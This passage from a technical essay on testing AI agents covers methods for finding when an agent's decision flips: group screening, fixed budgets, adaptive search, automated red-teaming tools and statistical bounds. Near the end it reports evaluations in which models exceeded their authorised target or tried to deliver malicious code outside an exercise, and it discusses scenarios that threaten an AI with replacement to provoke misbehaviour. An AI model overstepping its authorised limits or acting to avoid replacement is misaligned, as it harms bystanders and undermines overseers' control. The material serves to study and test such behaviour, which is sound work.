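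Constructed designs, such as the 24-point array for the depot, can do better than random corners. But that array's exact balance requires at least two points per factor, so 100 factors would need at least 200 points, more than the 128 random corners. With many factors, it makes sense to give up exact balance and keep only the coverage.

### Screening factors in groups

If only a few factors matter, the tester can use *group screening*, which means changing many factors at once and then looking more closely at the groups that have an effect. According to *Design of Experiments for Screening*, the method grew out of a way to find people with a disease by testing pooled blood samples. *Sequential bifurcation* (Bettonvil, 1989) describes an efficient version that repeatedly splits groups in half.

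Suppose another version of the depot agent has the margin 3 − 2 × x5 − 2 × x9, so only the signs of damage and the weather affect it. The tester knows that +1 is the adverse end of every factor, but not which factors affect the margin. All factors start at 0.

| Factors set to +1 | Margin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | baseline |
| x1 to x12 | −1 | the decision flips |
| x1 to x6 | 1 | each half lowers the margin by 2 |
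| x1 to x3 | 3 | x1, x2 and x3 have no effect |
| x1 to x9 | −1 | x10, x11 and x12 have no effect |
| x1 to x4 | 3 | x4 has no effect |
| x1 to x5 | 1 | x5 lowers the margin by 2, and x6 has no effect |
| x1 to x7 | 1 | x7 has no effect |
| x1 to x8 | 1 | x8 has no effect, so x9 lowers the margin by 2 |

The tester finds the flip at the second point and uses the other seven to explain it. If the tester knows which direction is adverse for each factor and the effects are additive, two points are enough to determine whether any flip exists, regardless of the number of factors.

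Bettonvil gives the worst-case cost. If r of 2^m factors are active, it is

1 + 2^l + r × (m − l) points,

where l is the smallest whole number for which 2^l is at least r. This grows roughly as r × log d. Finding three active factors among 1,024 takes at most 29 points, compared with 116 for an older method that forms groups only once. The cost is lower when active factors are close together in the list. In an example with 128 factors, three of them active, the method needed 16 points instead of the worst-case 20.

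There isn't much room to reduce the number of tests further. Three active factors among 100 can be any of 161,700 sets, and a yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of possibilities, so finding the right set takes at least 18 tests. *A Diagonal Splitting Algorithm for Adaptive Group Testing* (2023) gives the general limit for r active factors among d, which is of order r × log(d/r). Testing in groups saves tests only when r is small relative to d. According to *Group Testing* (2019), when a large enough share of the factors is active, it is no better than testing them one by one.

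Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson (2003), in *Finding the Important Factors in Large Discrete-Event Simulation*, applied the method to a 92-factor model of an Ericsson supply chain. They identified the 11 most important factors by testing 21 combinations, running each five times. Changing each factor alone in both directions would have taken 185 combinations.

### When group screening fails

Effects in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose x6 in the example raises the margin by 2 instead of having no effect. Setting x1 through x6 to +1 then leaves the margin at 3, so the tester wrongly discards the whole group, including x5. The corner with every factor at +1 now has a margin of 1, so the first two points no longer reveal the flip either.

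Kleijnen and colleagues advise testing a factor on its own if its direction is uncertain, and report that directions are usually easy to work out in practice. That may be true of supply chains, where faster transport lowers costs, but it is a less safe assumption for language models. In the moral choices that Blandfort and colleagues studied, 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue. If each of twelve factors independently had that chance of going against the tester's guess, the tester would get all twelve right only about 10% of the time. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, raise a similar concern about simulation models that suppliers deliver in sealed form.

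A small fractional factorial can estimate the directions before the screening starts. *Design of Experiments for Screening* describes another remedy, which is to repeat the screening with new random groups and randomly swapped high and low labels. Two factors that cancel in one round are then unlikely to cancel in every round, but the extra rounds require more points.

Interactions are a separate difficulty. *Factor screening for simulation with multiple responses* (Shi, Kleijnen and Liu) lists the assumption that two factors with no important effects of their own have no important interaction. Case B violates this assumption if its margin does not change until the last condition is met.

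Known directions still make Case B easy, even if the tester sees only the decision. The agent holds the shipment when every factor is at its adverse end (low for x1, high for x5 and x6). The tester then uses bisection to find the shortest run of adverse factors, starting from x1, that still flips the decision when the rest are at the baseline. This run ends at x6, so x6 is necessary. The tester keeps x6 adverse and repeats the search to find x5, then searches a third time to find x1. The procedure takes at most 12 points, including the baseline. It works as long as moving a factor to its adverse end never undoes a flip.

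### Points needed for 6 to 100 factors

Random searches in the table have a 95% chance of success. The group-screening figures are worst cases for three active factors with known directions and additive effects.

| Structure and method | d = 6 | d = 12 | d = 48 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped corner, any method | 61 | 3,892 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ |
| Coverage with h = 1/4, grid | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
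| Many small effects, uniform points | 190 | about 3,000 | 14 billion | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Many small effects, random corners | 26 | 154 | 27,000 | 33 million |
| Many small effects, single changes and a guided chain | 16 | 31 | 121 | 251 |
| Case B, uniform points | 191 | 191 | 191 | 191 |
| Case B, random corners | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| All three-factor combinations, random corners | 61 | 79 | 112 | 128 |
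| Three active factors, group screening | 7 | 11 | 17 | 20 |

Changing one factor at a time from the baseline takes 2d + 1 points for d factors, but with twelve or more factors it finds no flip in any of these structures unless the tester then combines the changes.

### Effective dimension

A tester seldom knows the structure in advance. *Effective dimension* measures how complicated a function is, rather than how many inputs it has. Kucherenko and colleagues use two versions. The first is the number of factors needed to account for 99% of the output's variance, including the interactions among them. The second is the largest number of factors that must interact at once to reach 99%, and it is 1 when separate effects are enough. For the margin in Case A, the first is 12 and the second is 1. For the decision in Case B, both are 3. For a decision that flips at a single corner among twelve factors,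 they are 12 and 10.

These numbers are hard to calculate directly. An easier one is the *mean dimension*, the sum of the total Sobol' indices, which shows how many factors typically act together. A tester can estimate it as follows:

1. Draw a random point and read the output.
2. Redraw one factor, read the output again, and take half the squared difference.
3. Average this over N repetitions, and do the same for every factor.
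4. Add up the averages and divide by the variance of the output.

*Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) compares three ways to arrange the points. Fresh pairs for every factor take 2Nd points, comparing all the factors with a shared starting point takes N(d + 1), and one long chain takes Nd + 1. With N = 100, the depot would need 2,400, 1,300 or 1,201 points. When points are reused, one extreme output distorts the estimates for several factors at once. Fresh pairs can therefore be more efficient when factors multiply each other, even though they take nearly twice as many points.

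They also measured a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The scores it computes just before its final probabilities had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0, so most of the variation came from pixels acting alone or in groups of two or three. This is encouraging when the margin can be read, because a margin is the same kind of quantity as those scores. But the network was a small image classifier, and a low mean doesn't rule out a rare interaction among many inputs.

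Mean dimension depends heavily on the choice of output. *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions* (Hoyt and Owen, 2019) shows that a yes-or-no output based on a simple weighted sum can have a mean dimension that grows with the square root of d, even though the sum has a mean dimension of 1. The paper's formula for yes-or-no outputs gives 6.5 for the decision in Case A. A decision that flips at only one combination of twelve two-valued factors has a slightly lower mean dimension, 6.0, but finding that combination takes thousands of points, while Case A takes 31. The mean dimension of the decision is a poor guide to how many points a search needs, so a tester should measure the margin if possible.

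All these measures depend on the factors' ranges, as the Sobol' indices do, so a tester who widens a range should estimate them again.

### Do goals cost more than facts?

Uncertain goals probably add more work to the search than uncertain facts. A planner multiplies each goal weight by an outcome, so the weight's effect depends on the facts. If sending the shipment and holding it would waste the same amount of stock, a one-at-a-time test of the weight on waste would show no effect.

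The strength of this interaction depends on the ranges of the weight and the outcome. Hoyt and Owen give a formula for the mean dimension of a product. If the weight and the outcome both vary evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, their product is almost additive, with a mean dimension of 1.04. If the outcome is instead equally likely to favour either action, the mean dimension rises only to 1.08. It reaches 2 if the weight is also as likely to be negative as positive, which is unusual for a goal.

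For an explicit planner, goals can require fewer runs than facts. With the facts fixed, the margin is a weighted sum of the differences between the two actions, one difference for each goal. The depot has five goals, counting prompt delivery. If the planner reports all five differences, one run is enough to calculate its decision for every possible set of weights. If it reports only the total margin, five runs with suitably different weights are enough to calculate the differences. The search then has to cover only the eight facts. With h = 1/4, that takes 65,536 combinations, or about 328,000 runs at five per combination, compared with 16.8 million for all twelve factors.

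We can't rely on this shortcut for language models, because they may not multiply weights by outcomes. Jaipersaud and Creager's results suggest that goals and harms mostly add up in log-odds, but Yamin and colleagues found that stating a probability changed a model's effective goals. Nobody seems to have measured directly whether an extra goal or an extra fact adds more work to a search.

The number of goal–fact pairs is a rough guide to how much work the search takes. The depot's four goal factors and eight facts form 32 pairs. A fifth goal factor would add eight pairs, and a ninth fact would add four. The goal factor adds more only because the depot has fewer goal factors than facts.

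### What the points cost in money and time

Short prompts cost very little to run. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated a cost of $95 for 24,000 runs of Claude Sonnet 4 on their driving prompts at September 2025 prices, or about 0.4 cents per run. Time can be the tighter limit when each run is long. One run of the Ericsson simulation took 40 minutes, and an AI agent's task could plausibly take as long. The table uses both figures and assumes five runs per point, done one at a time.

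| Search | Points | Cost at 0.4 cents per run | Time at 40 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, guided chain, d = 12 | 31 | $0.61 | 4 days |
| Case A, guided chain, d = 100 | 251 | $5 | 35 days |
| All three-factor combinations, d = 100 | 128 | $2.50 | 18 days |
| Case A, uniform points, d = 12 | about 3,000 | $59 | 14 months |
| Case A, random corners, d = 48 | 27,000 | $530 | 10 years |
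| Case A, uniform points, d = 48 | 14 billion | $270 million | 5 million years |

Long agent tasks also cost far more than 0.4 cents. At $5 per run, the chain with twelve factors would cost $775 and the uniform search $75,000.

Running many copies of the system at once shortens some searches more than others. Random points don't depend on each other, so with enough copies they all finish in 40 minutes. In a guided chain, each step depends on the previous result. With twelve factors, the 25 single changes can run together, but the remaining six steps must run one after another, so the search takes at least 4 hours and 40 minutes. Group screening can run all the splits at one level together, but the levels must run in sequence. For 100 factors, that takes eight rounds, or 5 hours and 20 minutes.

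## Dividing a fixed budget among the methods

None of the basic methods finds every kind of flip, so a tester with a fixed budget should combine them. The order matters because some methods work better with the results of others. Suppose the tester at the depot has a budget of 1,000 runs, which is 200 points at five runs each. Suppose also that the tester can read the margin, and that the margin in Case B stays flat until the last condition is met. The table shows one way to divide the runs and what each stage would find.

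| Stage | Points | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single changes | 25 | slopes predict the flip | no sign of the flip |
| 2. Two-level array | 24 | finds the flip | finds the flip |
| 3. Chains | 40 | find a flip with only seven changes | usually miss the flip |
| 4. Even sample | 64 | 6% chance of a flip | 63% chance of a flip |
| 5. Confirming and reducing flips | 47 | | |

### Why the stages come in this order

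Single changes come first because they are easy to interpret and show which end of each factor is adverse. If one of them flips the decision, the tester should find the threshold where this happens and narrow the factor's range to stop short of the threshold. Otherwise, about half of the array's points will flip for a reason the tester already knows, which hides any other causes.

The tester then uses the 24-point array to search for combinations. The array always finds the flip in Case B. In Case A, it has a 46% chance of finding the flip, which rises to 100% if the tester uses the slopes from the first stage to label each factor's adverse end as plus.

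The chains can start from the baseline and follow the steepest slopes, or they can start from the array points with the lowest margins among those that haven't flipped. In Case A, a chain needs six new points and flips the decision with seven changes, whereas the array's point changes all twelve factors. The other 34 points are for systems whose slopes change as the chain proceeds.

The first three stages mostly test the ends of each range. The even sample covers the middle, and would almost certainly catch the version of the agent that holds the shipment only when the supplier's record is between 0.3 and 0.7. Its size, 64 points, is also convenient for a Sobol' sequence. The points don't depend on earlier results, so a tester short of time can run them alongside the other stages.

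The last 47 points provide 235 runs. In Case B, the tester could spend them like this:

- 75 runs to retest the array's three flips, with 25 runs each
- 25 runs on neutral rewordings of the baseline
- 60 runs to find out which changes one of the flips needs
- 25 runs to confirm the reduced flip
- 45 runs to locate the thresholds of the three factors that matter

That leaves five runs. If noise produces several false flips in the earlier stages, the tester will have to retest those flips with runs meant for the thresholds.

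### With a quarter of the budget

With 250 runs, or 50 points, the tester should keep the array and drop the single changes and the chains. The array also gives slopes, and one more point at the predicted worst corner checks for a flip like Case A's. The plan is then one baseline point, 24 array points, the predicted corner and 12 evenly spread points, which leaves 60 runs for confirmation.

This still catches both cases if the tester can read the margin. The main loss is in the even sample. Sixty-four random points have a 95% chance of hitting a flip region that fills at least 4.6% of the space, but with 12 points the region must fill at least 22% for the same chance. The tester can also confirm only one or two flips.

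### When to depart from the plan

If the tester can't read a margin and doesn't know which directions are adverse, they have no way to guide the chains. Using the chains' 40 points for random corners instead raises the chance of finding a flip in Case A from the array's 46% to 75%.

If the tester knows the directions, they should test the baseline first and then the corner where every factor is adverse. That corner flips the decision in both cases, and bisection can then find the changes responsible.

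With 100 factors, testing each factor on its own would take 201 points, more than the whole budget. Group screening needs fewer points if the direction of each factor's effect is known and the effects are roughly additive. Otherwise, 128 random corners cover every three-factor combination with 95% probability.

A system that is undecided at the baseline needs more runs per point rather than more points. If the true rate of the baseline choice is 60% everywhere, the majority of five runs will show a false flip 32% of the time. Reporting that the decision is unstable at the baseline may be more useful than searching for ways to flip it.

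For a system that is usually consistent, five runs per point can be wasteful in the even sample. The tester can instead run each point once and add four more runs only if the first result differs from the baseline decision. If the system makes its baseline choice 90% of the time outside the flip region, each point there takes 1.4 runs on average, so 320 runs cover about 229 points instead of 64. If the system makes the new choice in 70% of runs at a flipped point, the tester will miss some flips because the first run matches the baseline, but the chance of finding the flip in Case B still rises from 57% to 90%. This shortcut doesn't suit the earlier stages, where the tester needs choice rates to estimate slopes.

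### Searching for the boundary with a Gaussian process

The plan fixes most of its points in advance. An adaptive method uses all the results so far to choose the next point. One common approach is to fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every untested point a predicted margin m and a standard deviation s. The standard deviation is small near tested points and grows with distance from them. To find the edge of the flip region, where the margin is zero, the *straddle rule* tests the point with the highest value of

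1.96 × s − |m|.

For example, a point with m = 0.2 and s = 0.3 scores 0.39, while one with m = 1.5 and s = 1.2 scores 0.85. The rule picks the second point because its margin is uncertain enough that it could be below zero. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) also describes a variant that narrows a range of plausible margins for each point as results arrive. Once the whole range lies on one side of zero, the point needs no further testing.

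These methods can beat a fixed design when the margin changes smoothly and depends on few factors, because they put most of the points near the boundary. They can also help decide when to stop. *Actively Learning Joint Contours of Multiple Computer Experiments* (2025) suggests ending the search after too many exploratory steps in a row without progress towards the target.

The straddle rule fails in Case B. Until the first flip, every measured margin is 3, so the model predicts 3 everywhere and the rule picks the point with the largest standard deviation. The standard deviation depends only on where the earlier points were, not on their results, so the search spreads its points out much as a space-filling design would, but with more computation.

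If the margin jumps from 3 to −1 without passing through zero, a smooth model blurs the jump and can put the boundary in the wrong place, even after a flip has been found. Betti and colleagues instead train a classifier on labels that correspond to "flip" and "no flip", then choose new points spread along the estimated boundary. Always choosing the points closest to the boundary tends to test the same stretch repeatedly and can miss a second region. Their method generally needed fewer runs than the alternatives on simulations with sudden jumps, but they tested it only on systems without random output. The classifier also needs at least one flip before it can draw a boundary.

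Random output is a particular problem here because a system's choices are least consistent near the boundary. At a margin of 0.2 in log-odds, the system makes its baseline choice 55% of the time, and distinguishing that from an even split takes nearly 400 runs. Some methods allow for noise, including the one in *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation* (2025), but a tester who sees only choices still needs repeated runs. With twelve factors and 200 points, a Gaussian process is probably worth trying only after the earlier stages have narrowed the search to a few factors.

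### Thompson sampling

A *bandit rule* divides tests among groups instead of choosing exact points. The name comes from the problem of dividing plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. In *Thompson sampling*, a group that has produced f flips in n tests gets a random draw from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1),

which represents the plausible flip rates for that group. The tester then tests the group with the highest draw.

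Suppose one group has produced no flips in one test and another has produced three in ten. Draws for both groups average one third, but 16% of the first group's draws exceed 0.6, compared with only 3% of the second's. The rule therefore returns to groups that have produced flips but still sometimes selects groups that have had few tests.

The rule works best when there are few groups and their flip rates differ widely. In Case B, the tester could form 24 groups, each fixing one factor at one end of its range and setting every other factor to a randomly chosen end. Fixing a low weight on money doubles the chance of a flip from 12.5% to 25%. But reliably telling those rates apart takes about 150 tests per group, far more than the budget allows. If flips are much rarer, every group's flip count stays at zero for most of the search, and the rule mostly picks whichever groups have had the fewest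 tests.

### What recent testing systems do

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses Thompson sampling to look for failures in language models and agents. The system, from Microsoft Research, tests each of 12 risk categories once before favouring the weaker ones. In one example with 99 tests, the 13th test found the first problem. Of the 87 tests after the initial pass, 58 went to the two weakest categories.

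One experiment used 49 pairings of a model that writes the tests with a model that judges the answers. The target, Kimi K2.6, failed between 8% and 77% of the adaptive tests, compared with 0 to 5.5% when the researchers replayed fixed prompts. The choice of model to write the tests accounted for 74% of the variation between pairings. The higher failure rates on adaptive tests don't show how much allocating tests by Thompson sampling helped, because CART also rewrites the prompts. A fairer comparison would use the same rewriting method but divide the tests evenly among the categories.

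*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. It builds each new test in the task category with the fewest tests so far. Whenever it finds a new kind of failure, it schedules three "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected cause but change details such as the subject or file format. After three sibling attempts in a row, it must explore again.

They had considered a bandit rule that favors groups with few tests by adding a bonus of √(ln N / n), where N is the total number of tests and n is the number in the group. With N = 30 and n = 2, the bonus is 1.3, while the reward for a successful test can't exceed 1. The bonus would largely determine the choice, so with so few tests they might as well pick the least-tested group directly.

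Of the 94 failure explanations that the researchers tested on at least three siblings, 48 recurred in none of them and only 20 recurred in at least two-thirds. A tester who finds a flip should likewise reserve some runs for new scenarios with the same goals and facts. Building these scenarios also uses part of the budget, since many attempts fail. Out of 1,451 attempts to build a test, automatic checks rejected 349 and a reviewing model rejected another 638.

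### Does searching for novelty help?

CureFuzz and MDPFuzz, the fuzzers compared with AIProbe earlier, also choose which scenario to alter next. CureFuzz, described in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024), favours scenarios in which the agent earned a low reward, small changes had large effects, or the resulting states were unfamiliar. It measures unfamiliarity by training one neural network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is poor for states that were rare in the first network's training, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state.

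In its developers' 12-hour tests, CureFuzz found 295 crashes in a driving simulator, against 120 for MDPFuzz. With a two-legged walking robot, it found about five times as many crashes as MDPFuzz. But Kang, You and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where they compared updated versions and included random testing. The table shows averages over five 12-hour repetitions. Its last column gives the number of clusters formed by the starting conditions of the driving crashes.

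| Method | Robot: tests | Robot: distinct crashes | Driving: tests | Driving: distinct crashes | Driving: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 | 2 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 | 4 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2,217 | 140 | 12 |

With the robot, random testing beat CureFuzz largely because it completed five times as many tests. That advantage mostly disappears when each run is slow or expensive, as it is with many AI agents. The driving results are therefore a better guide. There, CureFuzz found crashes at about the same rate as random testing but in more varied conditions, while MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many. (MDPFuzz's driving results varied greatly between repetitions.)

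Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, gave every method 5,000 tests, so a faster method could not run more of them. MDPFuzz beat random testing in six of seven domains, but a simpler version that ignored novelty and kept altering scenarios with low rewards always found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz. In the hardest domain, where the agent failed about 0.5% of the time, all three methods performed equally well.

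Feedback about how close the agent is to failing seems more useful than novelty for finding many failures, but novelty can help find different kinds. Kang and colleagues found that different methods rarely discovered crashes from the same starting scenarios, which supports dividing a budget among several methods.

### Reducing a flip to the changes it needs

The array's first flip in Case B changes all twelve factors, so it doesn't yet explain much. The tester can reduce it as they would a chain, by undoing one change at a time and restoring a change only if the flip disappears without it.

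| Change undone | Decision | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| x1 (low weight on money) | send | restores it |
| x2, x3 and x4, in turn | hold | leaves them at 0 |
| x5 (strong signs of damage) | send | restores it |
| x6 (laboratory available) | send | restores it |
| x7 to x12, in turn | hold | leaves them at 0 |

This takes 12 points, or 60 runs, and leaves x1 = −1, x5 = +1 and x6 = +1. The array's three flips agree only on these three factors, so the tester could instead use only four points. The first undoes the other nine changes together and shows that the agent still holds the shipment, and the other three check x1, x5 and x6 separately.

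Three bisection steps per factor then narrow the thresholds. With x1 and x6 at their limits, the agent sends the shipment at x5 = 0.5 but holds it at 0.75 and 0.625, so the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.625. Doing the same for the other two factors brings the total to nine points, or 45 runs.

One pass isn't always enough, so the tester should repeat the process until no single change can be undone without ending the flip. In Case A, the array's last point has x1 to x11 at +1 and x12 at −1. Undoing x1, x2 and x3 raises the margin from −2 to −0.5. Undoing any of x4 to x11 would then raise it to 0 and end the flip, so the tester keeps those eight changes. Undoing x12 lowers the margin to −1, because that change had been pushing the agent towards sending. The tester can then undo x4 as well. This leaves seven changes, although a different order would give a different seven.

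### Describing the whole region with simple rules

A reduced flip is a single example, but people who have to act on the results also need to know which range of conditions leads to the same decision. Policy analysts face this problem too. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes how they test strategies against many plausible futures, then identify the scenarios that matter for policy. In *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, Bryant explains the second step, *scenario discovery*, in which algorithms look for sets of conditions where a policy may fail, so that decision-makers can prepare for them.

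The usual algorithm is the *patient rule induction method*, or PRIM. Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, sets out its main steps, which for flips are:

1. Start with a box that contains all the tested points.
2. Consider cutting a small share of the points, such as 10%, from the low or high end of each factor. Make the one cut that leaves the highest share of flips in the box.
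3. Repeat until the box contains only a set minimum number of points.
4. Choose one of the boxes produced along the way.

The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one bad cut does limited damage. The full version also tries to enlarge the final box. The tester can look for a second flip region by removing the points in the first box and starting again, as *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) describes.

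Analysts judge a box by its *coverage*, the share of all flips that it contains, and its *density*, the share of its points that are flips. They also prefer boxes that restrict few factors, since those are easier to understand. In Case B, the possible rules include:

| Rule | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| no restriction | 100% | 1.6% |
| x5 above 0.5 | 100% | 6.25% |
| x5 and x6 above 0.5 | 100% | 25% |
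| x5 and x6 above 0.5, x1 below −0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| x5 and x6 above 0.75, x1 below −0.75 | 12.5% | 100% |

The fourth rule describes the region exactly. Under it, the agent holds the shipment when the damage looks serious, a laboratory is available and money matters little. With 1,000 uniform points, PRIM would need about 40 cuts, each removing 10% of the remaining points, to reach this box, and only about 16 points would be left in it.

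The plan's even sample has only 64 points and would contain one flip on average, far too few for PRIM. Arzamasov shows that PRIM's boxes are largely random when there is little data. He instead trains another model on the results, uses it to label many new points without running the system, and applies PRIM to those. This cut the number of simulation runs needed by 75% on average. It still requires enough real flips to train the model, so at the depot, using nine points for bisection is a better use of the budget.

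Decision trees are the main alternative to PRIM. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), they often achieve better coverage and density, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

PRIM's boxes can't describe Case A well because the flip region has a diagonal edge. Every point in a box with all twelve factors above 0.5 is a flip, but the box covers only about 0.006% of all flips. The tester would do better to report the weighted-sum rule itself, which is that the agent holds the shipment when the twelve values add up to more than 6.

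## What a finished search allows one to claim

A single confirmed flip proves that the decision depends on the assumptions the tester changed. It doesn't matter whether the flip came from a random draw, a chain or a lucky guess.

The flip doesn't prove that either decision was wrong. In Case B, most people would probably hold the shipment under the same conditions. To call a decision wrong, the tester needs a separate standard, such as a rule the agent had to follow or the judgement of an expert who sees the same facts.

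### No flips in 64 random points

Suppose the tester draws 64 independent random points and finds no flips. If the flip region fills a share p of the space, this happens with probability (1 − p)^64. The tester can rule out any value of p that makes this probability less than 5%. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) = 4.6%.

The tester can say with 95% confidence that the flip region fills at most 4.6% of the space. (For N points, the bound is approximately 3/N.) The 95% confidence means that a tester who applies this method to many systems will state a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time.

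Case A easily satisfies this bound because its flip region fills only 0.10% of the space, so 64 random points miss it 94% of the time. Yet if the agent handled a million shipments under conditions spread evenly over the space, it would hold about a thousand of them. Ruling out a region of that size takes about 3,000 points without a flip.

The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every flip. At a flipped point, the agent makes its baseline choice in less than half of all runs, so taking the majority choice of five runs reveals the flip at least half the time. The bound therefore doubles to about 9% in the worst case.

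### Why chains and adaptive searches don't give this bound

The formula multiplies together one factor of 1 − p for each point, which is correct only if every point has the same chance of being a flip, whatever happened at the others. Points in a chain share most of their settings, so they don't meet this condition.

For example, 16 random chains of 12 steps contain 192 points. If none of them is a flip and the tester treats them as independent corners, the formula gives a bound of 1.5%. But in Case B, 12.5% of corners are flips, and there is a 12% chance that all 16 chains miss them. The tester can instead apply the formula to whole chains. If all 16 fail, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that a random chain of this kind finds a flip at most 17% of the time.

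An adaptive search has no fixed hit probability because it chooses each point in response to earlier results. It may never visit an area that looked unpromising at the start. A tester who combines several methods should calculate the bound only from the independent random points.

Evenly spread points can be more likely than independent points to miss a flip region. With two factors and two points, a Latin hypercube puts the points in diagonally opposite quarters of the square. If the flip region consists of two diagonally opposite quarters, both points miss it half the time, whereas two independent points would both miss it only a quarter of the time. The even sample in the 200-point plan should therefore use independent points if the tester wants to report the 4.6% bound.

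Other searches support different claims when they find nothing:

| Search with no flips | What it rules out, if the tester recognises every flip |
|---|---|
| Single changes to both ends of each range | a flip at those ends with every other factor at the baseline |
| The 24-point array | a flip that any four or fewer factors cause at the ends of their ranges, whatever the others are |
| A chain | a flip at the points on that chain |
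| 64 independent random points | a flip region above 4.6% of the space, with 95% confidence |

### The share depends on the ranges and scenarios

The 4.6% is a share of the space the tester sampled, weighted by the sampling rule. In Case B, flips make up 1.6% of uniformly sampled points and 12.5% of corners, and there are none if every range stops at 0.5. As Järviniemi and colleagues note in their 12-factor study, no distribution is canonical. The bound describes the chance of a flip in real use only if the tester draws the goals and facts as often as the system will meet them.

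This freedom can tempt a tester to adjust the ranges until the result looks better. For models that inform policy, Saltelli and colleagues describe a remedy called *sensitivity auditing*, in which an analyst checks whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainty in the inputs. For a search, the simplest safeguard is to fix the ranges before the first run. If the tester later narrows a range because a flip looks unrealistic, the report should still include that flip.

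The choice of scenarios can matter even more. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two models at the UK AI Security Institute on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 32% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra therefore did worse in these challenges, although it had the clean result in the other set of scenarios. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

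### How likely, how near and how costly a flip is

Three properties of a flip are easy to confuse. Its *likelihood* is the chance that the real goals and facts fall in the flip region. Its *nearness* is how far the goals and facts must move from the baseline to reach that region. Its *severity* is how much worse the outcome is if the system makes the wrong decision.

The distance to the nearest flip is a poor guide to how likely flips are. In both depot cases, the tester can flip the decision by moving factors just beyond 0.5, but not by any smaller change. However, Case A needs all twelve factors to move that far together, while Case B needs only three, so flips are about 15 times as common in Case B.

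Neither property includes cost. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, argue that medical researchers often exaggerate how sensitive a decision is because they look only at how easily it changes. When two treatments are almost equally good, new evidence can easily reverse the choice, but the patient loses little if the doctor picks the wrong one. They propose a measure that combines likelihood and cost, the *expected value of perfect information*. This is the average gain from learning an uncertain fact before deciding:

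value of information = chance that the fact changes the best decision × average gain when it does.

Suppose holding the shipment is worth £50,000. In one situation, the only uncertainty is the courier's fee. Sending the shipment is worth £52,000 if the fee is low (60% probability) and £48,000 if it is high. The average is £50,400, so the agent sends it. In another situation, the only uncertainty is whether the batch is contaminated. Sending the shipment is worth £60,000 if the batch is clean and loses £140,000 if the batch is contaminated (2% probability). The average is £56,000, so the agent sends it again.

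| | Courier's fee | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of sending over holding | £400 | £6,000 |
| Chance that holding is better | 40% | 2% |
| Gain from holding in that case | £2,000 | £190,000 |
| Value of information | £800 | £3,800 |

The decision looks much more fragile in the first situation, where the two options are nearly equal and the best choice changes 40% of the time. But knowing whether there is contamination is worth almost five times as much as knowing the fee. If a conclusive check costs £2,000, the depot should pay to test for contamination and accept the uncertainty about the fee.

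Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, applied the measure to a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best option, surgery followed by radiation, gave an average of 108 extra quality-adjusted weeks of life. The original analysts had judged the choice sensitive to five uncertain quantities, mainly by checking how close each was to its threshold. Learning any one of the five exactly would have added less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks. The most valuable quantity to learn, the chance of disease-free survival with radiation alone, was not among the five. Learning all the uncertain quantities together would have added about six weeks.

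The measure needs adjusting for AI systems because it assumes that the decision-maker would use the new information well. An AI system may instead change a good decision to a bad one. In that case, the tester should multiply the chance of meeting the conditions that cause this change by the harm the new decision would do. If the cause is a changed goal, the tester should calculate the harm using the goals the system is supposed to have. Otherwise, if the agent's new goals left out patients' welfare, the calculation would leave out harm to patients.

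### Scenarios tuned until they misbehave

A *circular analysis* uses the same results both to choose a scenario and as evidence about it. As explained earlier, regression to the mean can then make something look like a cause when it isn't, and the error can be large. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario that threatens an AI with replacement, and the model misbehaves in 10% of runs of every version, with or without the threat. The tester runs each version ten times and keeps the one with the most misbehaviour, which on average occurs in about three of its ten runs. When the tester runs that version ten more times without the threat, the model misbehaves about once on average, so the threat appears to have tripled the rate.

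Fresh runs of the chosen version, with and without the threat, solve this part of the problem, but a second part remains if the tuning really works. When the tester has adjusted every detail to provoke misbehaviour, almost any change may reduce it, even a new company name. A useful control is to keep the threat, change some irrelevant details, and see whether the rate of misbehaviour falls as much as it does when the threat is removed.

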